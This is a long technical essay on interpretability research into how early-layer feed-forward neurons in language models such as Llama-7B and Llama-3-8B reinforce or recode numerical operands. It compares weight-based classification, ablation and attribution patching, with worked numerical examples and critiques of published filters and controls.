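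In a pure enrichment neuron, the gate, input and output vectors all lie along one line. Such a neuron might detect "three" and strengthen it, while a depletion neuron would weaken it. In the conditional classes, the gate vector points in a different direction, so a neuron might strengthen "three" only when the text looks like a sum. A proportional change neuron writes the direction its gate detects, but the input vector determines the amount and sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes a different direction from the ones it detects.

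Suppose that at the token "3", a hypothetical neuron has a gate reading $g \cdot x$ of 2 and a $u \cdot x$ of 1.5. Most of the 12 models apply the function $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ to the gate reading, which turns the 2 into 1.76. The activation is then $1.76 \times 1.5 = 2.64$. If the output vector has length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for "three", the neuron adds $2.64 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.21$ to the stream along that direction.

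How large an increase 0.21 is depends on how much of "three" the stream already contained. If $u$ has length 1 and points exactly along "three", the stream had a component of 1.5 in that direction, and the neuron raises it by 14% (ignoring layer normalisation). The neuron also adds a component of about 0.16 perpendicular to "three", because its output vector has a cosine of 0.8 with that direction. This perpendicular component may be noise, or it may be a feature that the stream lacked, in which case the neuron amplifies one feature and creates another.

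The same weights can also have the opposite effect. Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so with a gate reading of −1 the activation becomes −0.40 and the neuron removes 0.03 of "three". Gerstner and Schütze found such a reversal in OLMo-7B. Neuron 9,634 in layer 31 is a depletion neuron for "again", but it reinforces "again" after words such as "once", where the stream contains only a little of it. The classes therefore describe what a neuron usually does, and its activation at "3" is still needed to determine what it does there.

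### Enrichment in the early-middle layers

In all 12 models, the median cosine between input and output vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, the example Gerstner and Schütze describe most fully, about 25% of neurons write a direction they detect, with either sign, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Fewer neurons in the late layers write what they detect, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

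Late layers only tend towards depletion. Even in OLMo-7B, which has more conditional depletion neurons than most of the models, the two depletion classes make up less than 4% of all neurons. The pattern in early layers is much stronger. Chance alignment doesn't explain it, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, far below the threshold.

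This fits Yu and Ananiadou's account fairly well. Layers 7 to 11 of a 28-layer model correspond roughly to layers 8 to 13 of a 32-layer model such as Llama-7B, where their two example neurons are in layers 11 and 12. But if half the neurons at that depth pass the test regardless of what they respond to, passing it doesn't distinguish number neurons from the rest. The result supports the more general idea that neurons in the middle of the early layers strengthen features, presumably including numerical ones.

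The first layer varies much more between models, so there is no general rule about whether it strengthens or rewrites features. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in layer 0 are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, but the share rises again to around 25% per layer in layers 11 to 17. These neurons are also common in the OLMo models from the first layer on.

The pattern also may not extend to models with plain neurons, such as GPT-J and Pythia. Gerstner and Schütze point out that Gurnee and colleagues, who made a similar comparison in GPT-2, found depletion neurons mostly in the *earlier* layers. Yu and Ananiadou repeated their ablation in GPT-J, so someone would need to measure that model's neurons separately.

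### Related is not the same

A cosine of 0.6 is high for two vectors in this space, but it means that only 36% of the output vector's squared length lies along the detected direction. Cosines close to 1 almost never occur in these models. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that the neurons add new but related information, so they call this "enrichment". Their example is a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". They keep "magnification" for a neuron whose output has the same meaning as its input.

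Writing "Dublin" counts as creating a feature under the definition above unless "Dublin" was already in the stream. Some of their examples from layer 4 of OLMo-7B seem to both amplify and create features. Neuron 10,995 is active on "Massachusetts", and its gate and output vectors both favour "Massachusetts" and "Boston" when projected with the embedding matrix. A similar number neuron might be active on "3" and write both "three" and "triangle".

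One neuron can also hold several unrelated meanings. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weight vectors into "channels", each associated with its own set of tokens. Different inputs activate different input channels, but every output channel contributes whenever the neuron is active. Removing one output channel cut the expression of its tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens slightly more frequent. For example, a neuron that detected both "three" and "Tuesday" and always wrote "three" would amplify the "three" feature at "3" but create it at "Tuesday". A single cosine for the whole neuron can't distinguish these two cases.

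The threshold also errs in the other direction, excluding some neurons that write what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular but still detect the same concept. They call this "double checking". In two dimensions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. A neuron that uses both vectors is strongly active only when both readings agree, so it detects the concept more precisely than it could with one.

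Suppose the output vector of such a neuron has a cosine of 0.45 with each of its two detecting vectors. The neuron counts as an orthogonal output neuron, but if the detecting vectors are perpendicular and equally long, its output vector has a cosine of 0.64 with their sum. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses this sum, or the difference, depending on the signs, as a gated neuron's "effective encoder". Comparing the output vector with the effective encoder would be a sensible addition to the test.

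Neuron 8,535 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B has a gate vector that projects to "one", and the reverse of its output vector projects to all variants of "one". Gerstner and Schütze still class it as orthogonal output, which shows that the gate vector and the reversed output vector can both project to "one" and have a low cosine similarity. The neuron is active on "Xbox", where they presume it reinforces "One" as the next word, so it doesn't show how early layers process operands.

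### What attention reads as "three"

For an operand there is a further complication, because the stream at "3" matters to the answer only through what attention copies to "=". Write $M$ for the value-output transformation $W_O W_V$ and $t$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to "three". The score for "three" after copying is

$$t \cdot Mx = (M^{\top} t) \cdot x$$

so attention in effect reads "three" from one particular direction, $r = M^{\top} t$, in the stream at the operand. (This ignores layer normalisation.) The embedding of "3" has some component along $r$, and everything perpendicular to $r$ has no effect on this score.

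In an invented example, the stream has three coordinates, attention reads "three" from the first coordinate only, and the embedding of "3" is $(1, 3, 0)$. A neuron detects the second coordinate and has the output vector $(1, 0, 3)$. That vector is perpendicular to the direction the neuron detects and has a cosine of only 0.1 with the embedding, so the weight test would class the neuron as orthogonal output. With an activation of 0.5, the neuron changes the stream to $(1.5, 3, 1.5)$. Attention then reads 1.5 instead of 1, a gain of 50%, but the amount of the original embedding in the stream grows by only 5%.

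The reverse is also possible. A neuron that detects and writes the second coordinate is a textbook enrichment neuron, but it doesn't increase the amount of "three" that attention receives. After layer normalisation, attention would receive slightly less, because the rest of the vector has grown.

A neuron can therefore amplify what attention reads without amplifying the raw direction, or amplify the raw direction without affecting what attention reads. Both can easily happen in real models, because each attention head in Llama-7B reads only 128 dimensions of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

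Neuron 4,072 in layer 12 may amplify what attention reads in this way. Its output vector and the embedding of "3" both favour "three" after layer 15's transformation, so both probably have a positive component along something like $r$. The few tokens they share before the transformation are weaker evidence that their raw directions are similar, because vectors with a low cosine similarity can still share a few tokens. Yu and Ananiadou do not report the cosine similarity. Neuron 2,258 shares no tokens with the embedding of "5" before the transformation, so it is the better candidate for a neuron that amplifies only what attention reads.

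The evidence for amplification is incomplete even for the version of "three" that attention reads. Yu and Ananiadou's ranking accounts for the neuron's activation, so neuron 4,072 must have been active at "3", but they don't report whether it is less active at "5" or at ordinary words. They also describe the transformation as that of a whole attention layer. Multiplying by the matrices of all 32 heads assumes that every head attends equally to the "3", but some heads may ignore it in an actual arithmetic problem. The relevant direction is the one read by the heads that copy the operand.

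### Turning a token into a range or a last digit

The first-layer neurons in Llama-3-8B, which respond to ranges and last digits, seem more likely to create features than to amplify them. Neuron 8,969, for example, can be interpreted as detecting that a number ends in 8 and adding this information to the residual stream.

The activation pattern gives a reason to doubt that the neuron creates the feature. A plain neuron can respond only to $k \cdot x$, the dot product of its input $x$ with a fixed vector $k$. If it is active only for numbers ending in 8, the embeddings of those numbers must already be separated from the rest along $k$. So the last digit was available before the neuron acted. *Convergent Evolution* also found this for pretrained models, using linear classifiers.

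The gated neurons in Llama-3-8B can combine readings from two directions. For example, a neuron whose gate detects even numbers and whose input vector detects numbers ending in 3 or 8 would activate strongly only for numbers ending in 8, although neither direction alone picks out those numbers. If the neuron writes the result to a previously unused direction, it creates a feature, in the sense that later layers can read "ends in 8" from that one direction. It adds no information, because the token already determines the last digit.

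Whether neuron 8,969 amplifies a feature or creates one depends on its output vector and can't be determined from its activations, which would look the same either way. If the vector points in a direction that the representations of numbers ending in 8 already share, the neuron strengthens the representation of their last digit. If it points in another direction, the neuron has recoded the digit.

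McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small does as well without the original embedding once the first layer has acted. This deletion test probably can't distinguish recoding from amplification, because the model would probably do well in either case. If the layer had written a large multiple of the embedding, removing the original would change mainly the length of the vector, and layer normalisation largely cancels changes in length.

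### Subject names in factual recall

The evidence that neurons create features is better for names than for numbers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". They projected the residual stream at the subject's last token into the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were in a set of words related to the subject, collected from Wikipedia. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens in layer 40 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "Avenger".

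The share of related words in the average embedding of the subject's tokens was 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J, and it rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's position in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues call this process "enrichment". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons carry it out, but they had not yet tested this by ablation.

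The two uses of "enrichment" may not match. Geva and colleagues found their effect in GPT-2, where depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers. A layer can evidently add many related words even when many of its neurons subtract what they detect. The role of the feed-forward layers may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more to recall at the subject's last token than the feed-forward layers do. But the Qwen models that Gerstner and Schütze tested show the usual pattern of conditional enrichment neurons.

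Yu and Ananiadou's work shows a weakness in this comparison. Projection misses the "three" in the embedding of "3", so it could also miss related words in the embedding of a name. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection is only approximate in early layers, but they think this is unlikely to explain the whole rise. A model also has more to add to a name than to a number. It can't get "Stark" from the spelling of "Iron Man", and it often has to combine several tokens to form a name, whereas "three" is little more than another way to write "3".

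### Applying the test to number neurons

No published study appears to have applied the weight test to neurons that process operands. Among recent work on arithmetic, *Modular Arithmetic* comes closest, but it compares activations with other activations. It measures how similarly the neurons for a digit activate on pairs of sums that share a step at that digit, such as 1+6 in the hundreds of both 154+635 and 137+611. In layer 15, the similarity for the hundreds was 0.87, compared with 0.70 for random pairs. The neurons evidently respond consistently to the same step, but the comparison does not involve what they write, and layers 15 to 17 are too late to bear on the early stage.

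The measurement would take little computation. A researcher could take the 1,953 neurons that Yu and Ananiadou selected in Llama-7B, or the 140 or so influential first-layer neurons in Llama-3-8B, and calculate the cosines between their detecting vectors and output vectors. The right comparison is with other neurons in the same layer, because enrichment is common at some depths.

To find out what attention receives, the researcher would use the heads that copy the operands, which for Llama-3-8B are already known. With $r$ as the direction from which such a head reads a numerical feature, the neuron's relative gain at an operand is

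$$\frac{a_n\,(r \cdot v_n)}{r \cdot x}$$

where $x$ is the stream just before the neuron acts. For the invented neuron with output vector $(1, 0, 3)$, the gain is 0.5. A small positive gain means that the neuron adds a little to a feature that is already strong. If $r \cdot x$ is near zero, the ratio becomes very large or meaningless, which is a sign of creation. Repeating this for other numbers would reveal whether the neuron favours the right one.

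A researcher could then check the interpretation by removing the component along $r$ from the neuron's input only. A neuron that responds to that component should become less active, while one that builds the feature from something else in the embedding should write as much of it as before.

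## What ablation and attribution show about these neurons

A neuron's weights can show that it amplifies the feature for "three" wherever it detects it, but the model may not use that output. To show that an early neuron matters to "3+5=", a researcher has to change its activation in a running model and measure the effect on the answer, or at least estimate that effect. Of the two groups that searched for early number neurons, Yu and Ananiadou selected neurons in Llama-7B by their weights and zeroed them. Nikankin and colleagues ranked first-layer neurons in Llama-3-8B by swapping activations between sums, then tested whether the top few were enough.

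### Needed or enough

Removing a set of neurons tests whether the model needs them. Testing whether they are enough requires a separate experiment that keeps the set and removes the rest, because a set can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose neurons A and B both write "three" at the token "3", and either one alone writes enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing only one of them does nothing because the other is still there, so neither is needed even though each is enough. If the model instead needs both contributions, removing either neuron ruins the answer, even though neither is enough by itself.

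Ranking neurons by disturbing one at a time misses both neurons in a pair that back each other up. Patching in the opposite direction can find them. The researcher starts from a run on a different number, where neither neuron writes "three", and pastes in A's activation from the run on "3". In this simple case, the answer moves towards 8. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call the two directions noising and denoising, and accept both as ways to define a neuron's contribution.

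Llama-7B loses over half of its correct answers without 1,953 of its early neurons, so it needs them for those answers. In Llama-3-8B, about 1% of the first layer's neurons are enough when layers 1 to 15 are intact, but this result doesn't show whether the model would fail without that 1%.

Yu and Ananiadou ran both tests on the deep neurons and added a more demanding test of sufficiency. They permanently removed 95% of the feed-forward neurons in layers 17 to 31 of Llama-7B, keeping those that mattered most for one-digit problems, then fine-tuned the model with small added matrices in layer 9. The pruned model solved 82.3% of two-digit problems, compared with 89.3% for a fine-tuned model that kept all its neurons. When they kept a random 5% instead, the score was 17.1%. The same experiment on layers 0 to 15 would give strong evidence on whether the selected early neurons are enough.

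### Zero, average or swap

An ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value, and the choice of value can change which neuron looks most important. Three invented neurons, whose output vectors have equal influence on the answer, illustrate this at the operand 68. A steady neuron has an activation of 5 on every number. A last-digit neuron has an activation of 3 on numbers ending in 8 and 0 on all others. A parity neuron has an activation of 2 on even numbers and −2 on odd ones, which is possible because gated neurons can have negative activations. The table shows how far each ablation method moves each neuron's activation at 68, with averages taken over the numbers from 0 to 99.

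| Neuron | Set to zero | Set to its average | Swapped for its value on 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Last digit | 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Each method ranks a different neuron first. If the replacement came from 38 instead of 17, none of the three activations would change, because 38, like the original number, is even and ends in 8.

The steady neuron carries no information about which number the model has read, but zeroing it might still make the model fail, because the later layers developed with its contribution always present. Replacing the last-digit neuron's activation with its average would set it to 0.3, a value it never has on any number. Kramár and colleagues define a contribution so that it excludes values the model never produces.

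Some of the 1,953 neurons in Llama-7B could therefore be steady ones. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that zeroing activations, adding noise to them and replacing them may give different results. Mean-ablating the same neurons would be a simple way to check. If the model still lost about half of its correct answers, the neurons would have to carry information that differs between sums. If the loss nearly disappeared, most of the original damage would have come from removing their steady contributions.

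Nikankin and colleagues used all three methods: they ranked neurons by swapping activations, tested sufficiency with average activations, and zeroed neurons in later layers to see which sums the model then got wrong. Different parts of their study therefore measure slightly different things. The most influential components were the same whether they measured effects on logits or probabilities.

### Reaching a neuron at "3"

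The log-probability score can't measure the contribution of a neuron that acted at "3", because the neuron has no term of its own in the residual stream at "=". Its contribution arrives there only through the output of attention heads, mixed with whatever else they copied. Kramár and colleagues likewise note that all feed-forward neurons at positions before the final token have zero direct effect on the output by definition.

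One could still get a number from the formula by adding the neuron's output to the stream at "=", but this would measure what the neuron would do if it acted there. For a hidden-interpretable neuron, the number would probably be close to zero, since its output vector doesn't favour number words before attention transforms it.

The neuron's real influence on "=" can take several routes:

- heads copy what it wrote at "3";
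- what it wrote changes how strongly heads attend to "3";
- later layers at "3" respond to it, and heads copy the result.

Yu and Ananiadou's method for finding query neurons follows the first route. In their study of factual questions, they divided each attention head into small "attention neurons", each of which detects one row $w_j$ of the matrix $W_V$ and writes one column of $W_O$. They took the 200 attention neurons that did most to raise the answer's probability and scored every earlier feed-forward neuron by a weighted sum:

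$$q_n = \sum_j c_j\,(w_j \cdot a_n v_n)$$

Here $c_j$ is the weight given to attention neuron $j$. A feed-forward neuron scores high if its output would activate the attention neurons that matter for the answer. Zeroing the top query neurons for each question did nearly as much damage in GPT-2 Large as in Llama-7B. Neurons that only helped activate others became rarer after about 60% of the model's depth. The very first layers played a large role in GPT-2 but not in Llama-7B, so their importance may depend on the model.

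The arithmetic version of the score has a single target, neuron 5,769, and leaves out how much each head attends to each token. Suppose a head gives "3" a weight of 0.9 and "5" a weight of 0.01. If a neuron at "5" has twice the inner product of a neuron at "3", it ranks higher but delivers only 1/45 as much through that head. A neuron that activates about equally for every number can also score high, because the formula uses its whole activation rather than the difference between numbers. The inner product is therefore best treated as a prediction about one route, which the ablation then tests. Yu and Ananiadou leave a comparison with causal and gradient-based methods to future work.

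### Estimating every neuron at once

Attribution patching takes all the routes into account. Like RelP, it multiplies a difference in activation by a gradient, but it uses the gradient of the full model instead of a simplified one. If $a_n'$ is the neuron's activation on another prompt and $y$ is some measure of the answer, such as the log probability of "8", the estimated effect of swapping the activation is

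$$\hat{I}_n = (a_n' - a_n)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_n}$$

The derivative captures the neuron's influence from "3" through every later layer, including the attention weights. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every neuron at every position. Exact patching of "3+5=" in Llama-7B would take about 1.4 million runs, one for each neuron at each of the four tokens.

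The formula assumes that the answer keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from $a_n$ to $a_n'$. This goes badly wrong when something downstream is saturated. Suppose a head at "=" divides its attention between "3" and one other token, and gives "3" the share

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ happens to equal the activation of one early neuron. On "3" the activation is 6, so the share is 0.998. On the other prompt it is 0, which lowers the share to 0.5. The true effect of the swap is therefore −0.498. But at $z = 6$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so the formula gives $-6 \times 0.0025 = -0.015$. That is about 34 times too small, and the neuron would vanish from the ranking.

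If the researcher makes the swap in the opposite direction, the slope at $z = 0$ is 0.25 and the estimated change is 1.5, about three times the true change of 0.498. An estimate of 1.5 is also impossible, since a share of attention can't exceed 1.

Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in Pythia-12B. To correct them, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them. They do this when testing one of the vectors that attention compares. This correction doesn't directly help with a feed-forward neuron several layers earlier that influences those vectors.

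They also found that estimates can fail when a neuron's effects nearly cancel. Suppose one route raises the answer by 1.0 and another lowers it by 0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the estimate for the second route is 10% too large, at 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. They reduced such errors by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They highlight three neurons that were badly missed before this change. One of them had no direct effect on the output, so cancellation can probably also hide a neuron at an operand.

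It is less clear how often the estimates are wrong. On a prompt asking for the country of a city, Kramár and colleagues found that the method missed a small minority of the important neurons. They recommend patching the top candidates exactly, which removes neurons ranked too high but doesn't recover those ranked too low. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports much poorer agreement between estimated and true effects for connections between components. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

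Most of the error seems to come from the rest of the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared how sharply the output curves in response to a change with how sharply the neuron's own nonlinear function curves. Across three families of models, the two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. If this holds for arithmetic, the effects of early neurons are probably among the hardest to estimate, because nearly the whole network comes after them.

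To correct for this, Zhang and Wang compute the next term of the approximation, which depends on the curvature, and distrust any estimate for which that term is relatively large. In the saturated example, the second term is −0.044, three times the size of the first, so their check would flag the neuron. Adding the second term gives −0.059, which is still far from −0.498. For changes this large, they divide the swap into smaller steps and correct each one.

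Exact measurements can help too. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that just four components accounted for 80% of the error in tests on GPT-2.

### Integrated gradients on longer sums

Another way to deal with saturation is to average the gradient over the whole path between the two activations:

$$(a_n' - a_n)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_n}\bigg|_{\,a_n' + \frac{k}{K}(a_n - a_n')}$$

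With six steps, the estimate for the saturated example is −0.37, and it approaches the true −0.498 as the number of steps grows. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied these integrated gradients to single feed-forward neurons, raising each from zero to its normal activation. This is in effect a gradual version of zero ablation, so a steady neuron could again get a high score. The study examined neurons only at the position where the model predicts the answer.

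Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, used the method on expressions with several operations, such as "9−(3+4)=", mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They scored the connections between components and treated each token position separately, so their results cover the operands. The highest-scoring 1% of connections recovered 85% of the full model's performance on average. At the operands, feed-forward modules affected the output only in the first 30 of 48 layers. At the last token, the positive effects were in layers 31 to 37.

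Some effects in the first layer were too large for the colour scale of Li and colleagues' chart, which fits the view that the first layer does most to reinforce the operands. An effect spread over 30 layers would fit the view that neurons in many layers reinforce them. Li and colleagues scored attention heads and whole feed-forward modules, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a few neurons or thousands produced the effect in each layer.

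They also tried to recover the operands' values by pasting the residual stream at each operand into another expression. The success rate fell slowly from around layer 15 and quickly from around layer 30. The slow decline is a little surprising if neurons reinforce the operands until attention copies them. The numbers may change into a form that the test can't recover, or the reinforcement may be too weak to offset everything else the layers add.

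### What random neurons control for

The random control in Llama-7B rules out the number of neurons removed as the cause of the damage, but the selected neurons could differ from random ones in other ways. They may have longer output vectors, have higher activations, be active on more kinds of text, or be in more sensitive layers.

Random neurons are also a weak baseline. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) patched each neuron in layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B and picked the 320 with the largest effects. Zeroing them reduced addition accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%, averaged over three sets. A random set this small seems to contain almost nothing the model needs, so almost any influential set would look special by comparison.

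A fairer control would match each selected neuron with another from the same layer that has a similar activation at the operands and an output vector of similar length. Another would repeat Yu and Ananiadou's filter with words for countries or colours instead of numbers. If zeroing the "country neurons" harmed arithmetic just as much, the filter would be finding neurons that matter for most tasks.

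The reverse test is to zero the number neurons and measure performance on tasks other than arithmetic, but Yu and Ananiadou report only arithmetic results for their early set. They ran a similar test on attention heads in their factual study. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one kind of knowledge in Llama-7B reduced the probability of the right answer by 48.2% for that kind, compared with 8.7% for unrelated kinds. The early neurons need a similar comparison, especially since Stolfo and colleagues found a strong early effect in tasks without arithmetic. The test text should contain no numbers, because a neuron that reinforces "3" in a sum might well reinforce it in a date.

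Some studies of neurons in later layers have used better controls, comparing effects across different arithmetic problems. Nikankin and colleagues grouped neurons from layers 16 to 31 of Llama-3-8B by the pattern they respond to, such as an even first operand. Zeroing a group lowered accuracy more, on average, on sums that fit the pattern than on other sums, whereas general damage would have affected both about equally.

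Du and colleagues got a similar result with the digits of the answer. They trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the sum from the activations of their 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. For example, zeroing up to 50 of the top neurons for a final 6 greatly reduced accuracy on sums ending in 6 but had a mild effect on other sums.

Du and colleagues then tried to produce a particular wrong answer. To change a final 6 to a 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activations on sums that end in 7. This can make the model answer "120+16=" with 137 instead of 136. Across all pairs of digits, the procedure worked for 81.4% of sums in the ones place and 68.1% in the tens place. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. They suspect that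 neighbouring digits are easier to exchange because of the helix.

This is much better evidence of a numerical role than lost accuracy, because a damaged model could give many wrong answers, and damage alone would not favor 137. The equivalent test for early neurons would change their activations at "3" to those they have at "4", leave the embedding unchanged, and check whether the model completes "3+5=" with 9. Gould and colleagues' edits to the first layer's output come closest, but they changed learned features instead of single neurons, and the task was counting up by one.

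### Redundancy and self-repair

An ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fit that pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. They explain the remaining accuracy partly by redundancy, since each sum fits several patterns and the neurons for its other patterns still push the model toward the right answer. For each sum, they then zeroed neurons for all the patterns it fits. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 neurons per layer this way was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. These neurons were also in the middle and late layers.

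Redundancy could be just as common in the early layers. In Llama-7B, raising the number of zeroed neurons from 510 to 1,953 increased the loss by only about ten points. The extra neurons may duplicate what the first 510 do, or they may have less to do with numbers, since they passed a looser filter.

One of the faster methods that Kramár and colleagues tested could help tell these apart. It patches many random subsets of neurons, then compares the average effect of subsets that include a given neuron with that of subsets that don't. Take neurons A and B again, either of which is enough, and suppose each subset includes each neuron with a probability of 10%. Patching A alone has no effect, but adding A makes the full difference in the tenth of cases where the subset also includes B, so the method estimates A's effect as a tenth of the full effect. Kramár and colleagues treat such interactions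 as a source of bias, but finding redundant neurons depends on them.

Unlike redundancy, self-repair is a response to the ablation. Later parts of the model compute from the altered stream, and their output may partly make up for the loss. Suppose the stream at "3" contains 10 units of "three", and a depletion neuron subtracts half of them, leaving 5. Without an early neuron that supplied 2 units, the stream contains 8 and the depletion neuron subtracts 4, leaving 4. Attention receives 1 unit less instead of 2, so the ablation measures only half of the early neuron's contribution. Layer normalisation can have a similar effect, because removing one contribution gives the rest a larger share of the stream.

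The attention head that McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small can also cause self-repair. It lowers the scores of tokens that earlier parts of the model already predict, so if an ablation weakens that prediction, the head lowers their scores less.

Self-repair affects the two main experiments on early neurons differently. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed their neurons and left the rest of the model free to compensate, so the loss they measured could understate what the neurons normally contribute. In the first-layer test by Nikankin and colleagues, the neurons fixed at their averages could not compensate, but those in layers 1 to 15 could. The small first-layer set might therefore be enough only because these later neurons strengthened a signal that was weaker than usual.

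### Whether different methods find the same neurons

The weaknesses of each method would matter less if weights, inner products, patching and gradients all picked out the same early neurons, but the available comparisons are about later layers. Du and colleagues had found 320 neurons by patching, and they applied Nikankin and colleagues' labelling rule to them, which is based on the prompts that most activate a neuron. Only 66 matched any of the digit patterns they were interested in. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of their own neurons, but they used a much longer list of patterns, including some about the operands.

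They also compared the sets of neurons that they found by patching for different operations in layers 16 to 31, taking the top 200 neurons per layer for each operation. Any two sets had an average overlap of 54%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. At that score, two sets of 3,200 neurons share about 2,240, or 70% of each set, so about 30% of each set is specific to one operation of the pair, rather than nearly half. Early neurons that process only the operands should overlap even more, since "3" is the same number in a sum and in a division.

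The two early sets can't be compared directly, because neuron 4,072 in one model has no counterpart in another. Comparing them would require running both selection methods on the same model, and GPT-J is the natural choice because both groups have already studied it. Its first layer has 16,384 neurons, so two random sets of 1% would share only one or two. Even a modest overlap between the neurons that pass the filter and those with the largest patching effects would therefore be hard to attribute to chance.

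## Whether the neurons can be described in words

Even if every method identified the same early neurons, researchers would still have to explain what those neurons do. Yu and Ananiadou describe neuron 4,072 in Llama-7B by its output ("three"), while Nikankin and colleagues describe neuron 8,969 in Llama-3-8B by the inputs that activate it (numbers ending in 8).

A researcher who calls a neuron interpretable could mean any of these things:

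- Vocabulary projection of its output vector gives meaningful tokens.
- The projection gives meaningful tokens only after a value-output transformation, which makes the neuron hidden-interpretable.
- The inputs that activate it have something in common that is easy to state.

### Readable inputs and unreadable outputs

Nikankin and colleagues list the activation pattern and the favoured tokens for a sample of neurons in Llama-3-8B. These neurons act at the end of the sum rather than at the operands, but they show how the two kinds of evidence can conflict.

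| Neuron | Most active on | Some of the number tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, neuron 9,208 | Additions with results from about 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Layer 30, neuron 9,988 | Multiplications involving multiples of 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
| Layer 16, neuron 360 | Subtractions whose second operand ends in 8 | 369, 271, 761, 762 |
| Layer 19, neuron 12,469 | Subtractions with no pattern they could name | 344, 3, 444, 509, 4 |

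Neurons 9,208 and 9,988 can be described in words from both their activations and their listed tokens. All ten tokens listed for neuron 9,988 are multiples of 13, which is hard to explain by how the numbers are written. Neuron 360 has a clear activation pattern, but only one of its ten tokens ends in 8. The tokens for neuron 12,469 are mostly made up of 3s, 4s and 5s, but its activations fit none of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues tried.

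Neuron 360 may still be useful even though its output is unreadable. A second operand ending in 8 doesn't determine the answer to a subtraction, so the neuron has no particular answer to promote. Nikankin and colleagues call such neurons "indirect heuristics" and think that many of them write features for later layers to use. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a neuron at "3" in "3+5=", because it has no information about the "5".

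The token lists also need careful interpretation because they include only numbers. Even a random vector would produce ten numbers, so a list is informative only if its numbers share a property. Yu and Ananiadou instead rank the whole vocabulary, so number words at the top of their lists are informative in themselves.

### How many neurons would pass the filter by chance

The evidence that Llama-7B has many hidden-interpretable neurons comes from the filter that counts words for numbers and operations. The filter applies up to 17 transformations to each neuron and takes 50 tokens from each result, so a neuron has many chances to match by accident.

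As a rough illustration, suppose 50 of Llama-7B's 32,000 tokens count as number or operation words, and the list of a random vector's top 50 tokens is a random draw from the vocabulary. The list then contains 0.08 such words on average. A single list has about a 0.3% chance of containing two or more, but the chance that at least one of 17 unrelated lists does is about 5%. The set at $M=2$ contains 1.1% of the neurons in layers 0 to 15. A share that small could arise by chance, so it is not evidence that those neurons write numerical features.

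The obvious way to test whether the selected neurons' numerical tokens appear by chance is to put random vectors through the same filter and count how many pass. Yu and Ananiadou's only control was to zero random neurons, which doesn't test this.

Their published counts allow a rough check. The count for $M=0$ suggests that the filter required *more than* $M$ matches, so 29.5% of the early neurons had at least one. If matches fell on neurons at random, the number per neuron would follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean $\lambda$ given by

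$$1 - e^{-\lambda} = 0.295, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.35$$

The next table compares the sets they found with the sizes that this distribution predicts.

| Threshold $M$ | Matches needed | Neurons found | Share of early neurons | Predicted by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,426 | 5.9% | about 8,600 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,953 | 1.1% | about 970 |
| 3 | 4 | 510 | 0.3% | about 80 |

On these assumptions, about half of the 1,953 neurons could be accidental matches, but only about a sixth of the 510. This would help explain why zeroing the larger set lowered Llama-7B's score by only ten points more than zeroing the smaller one.

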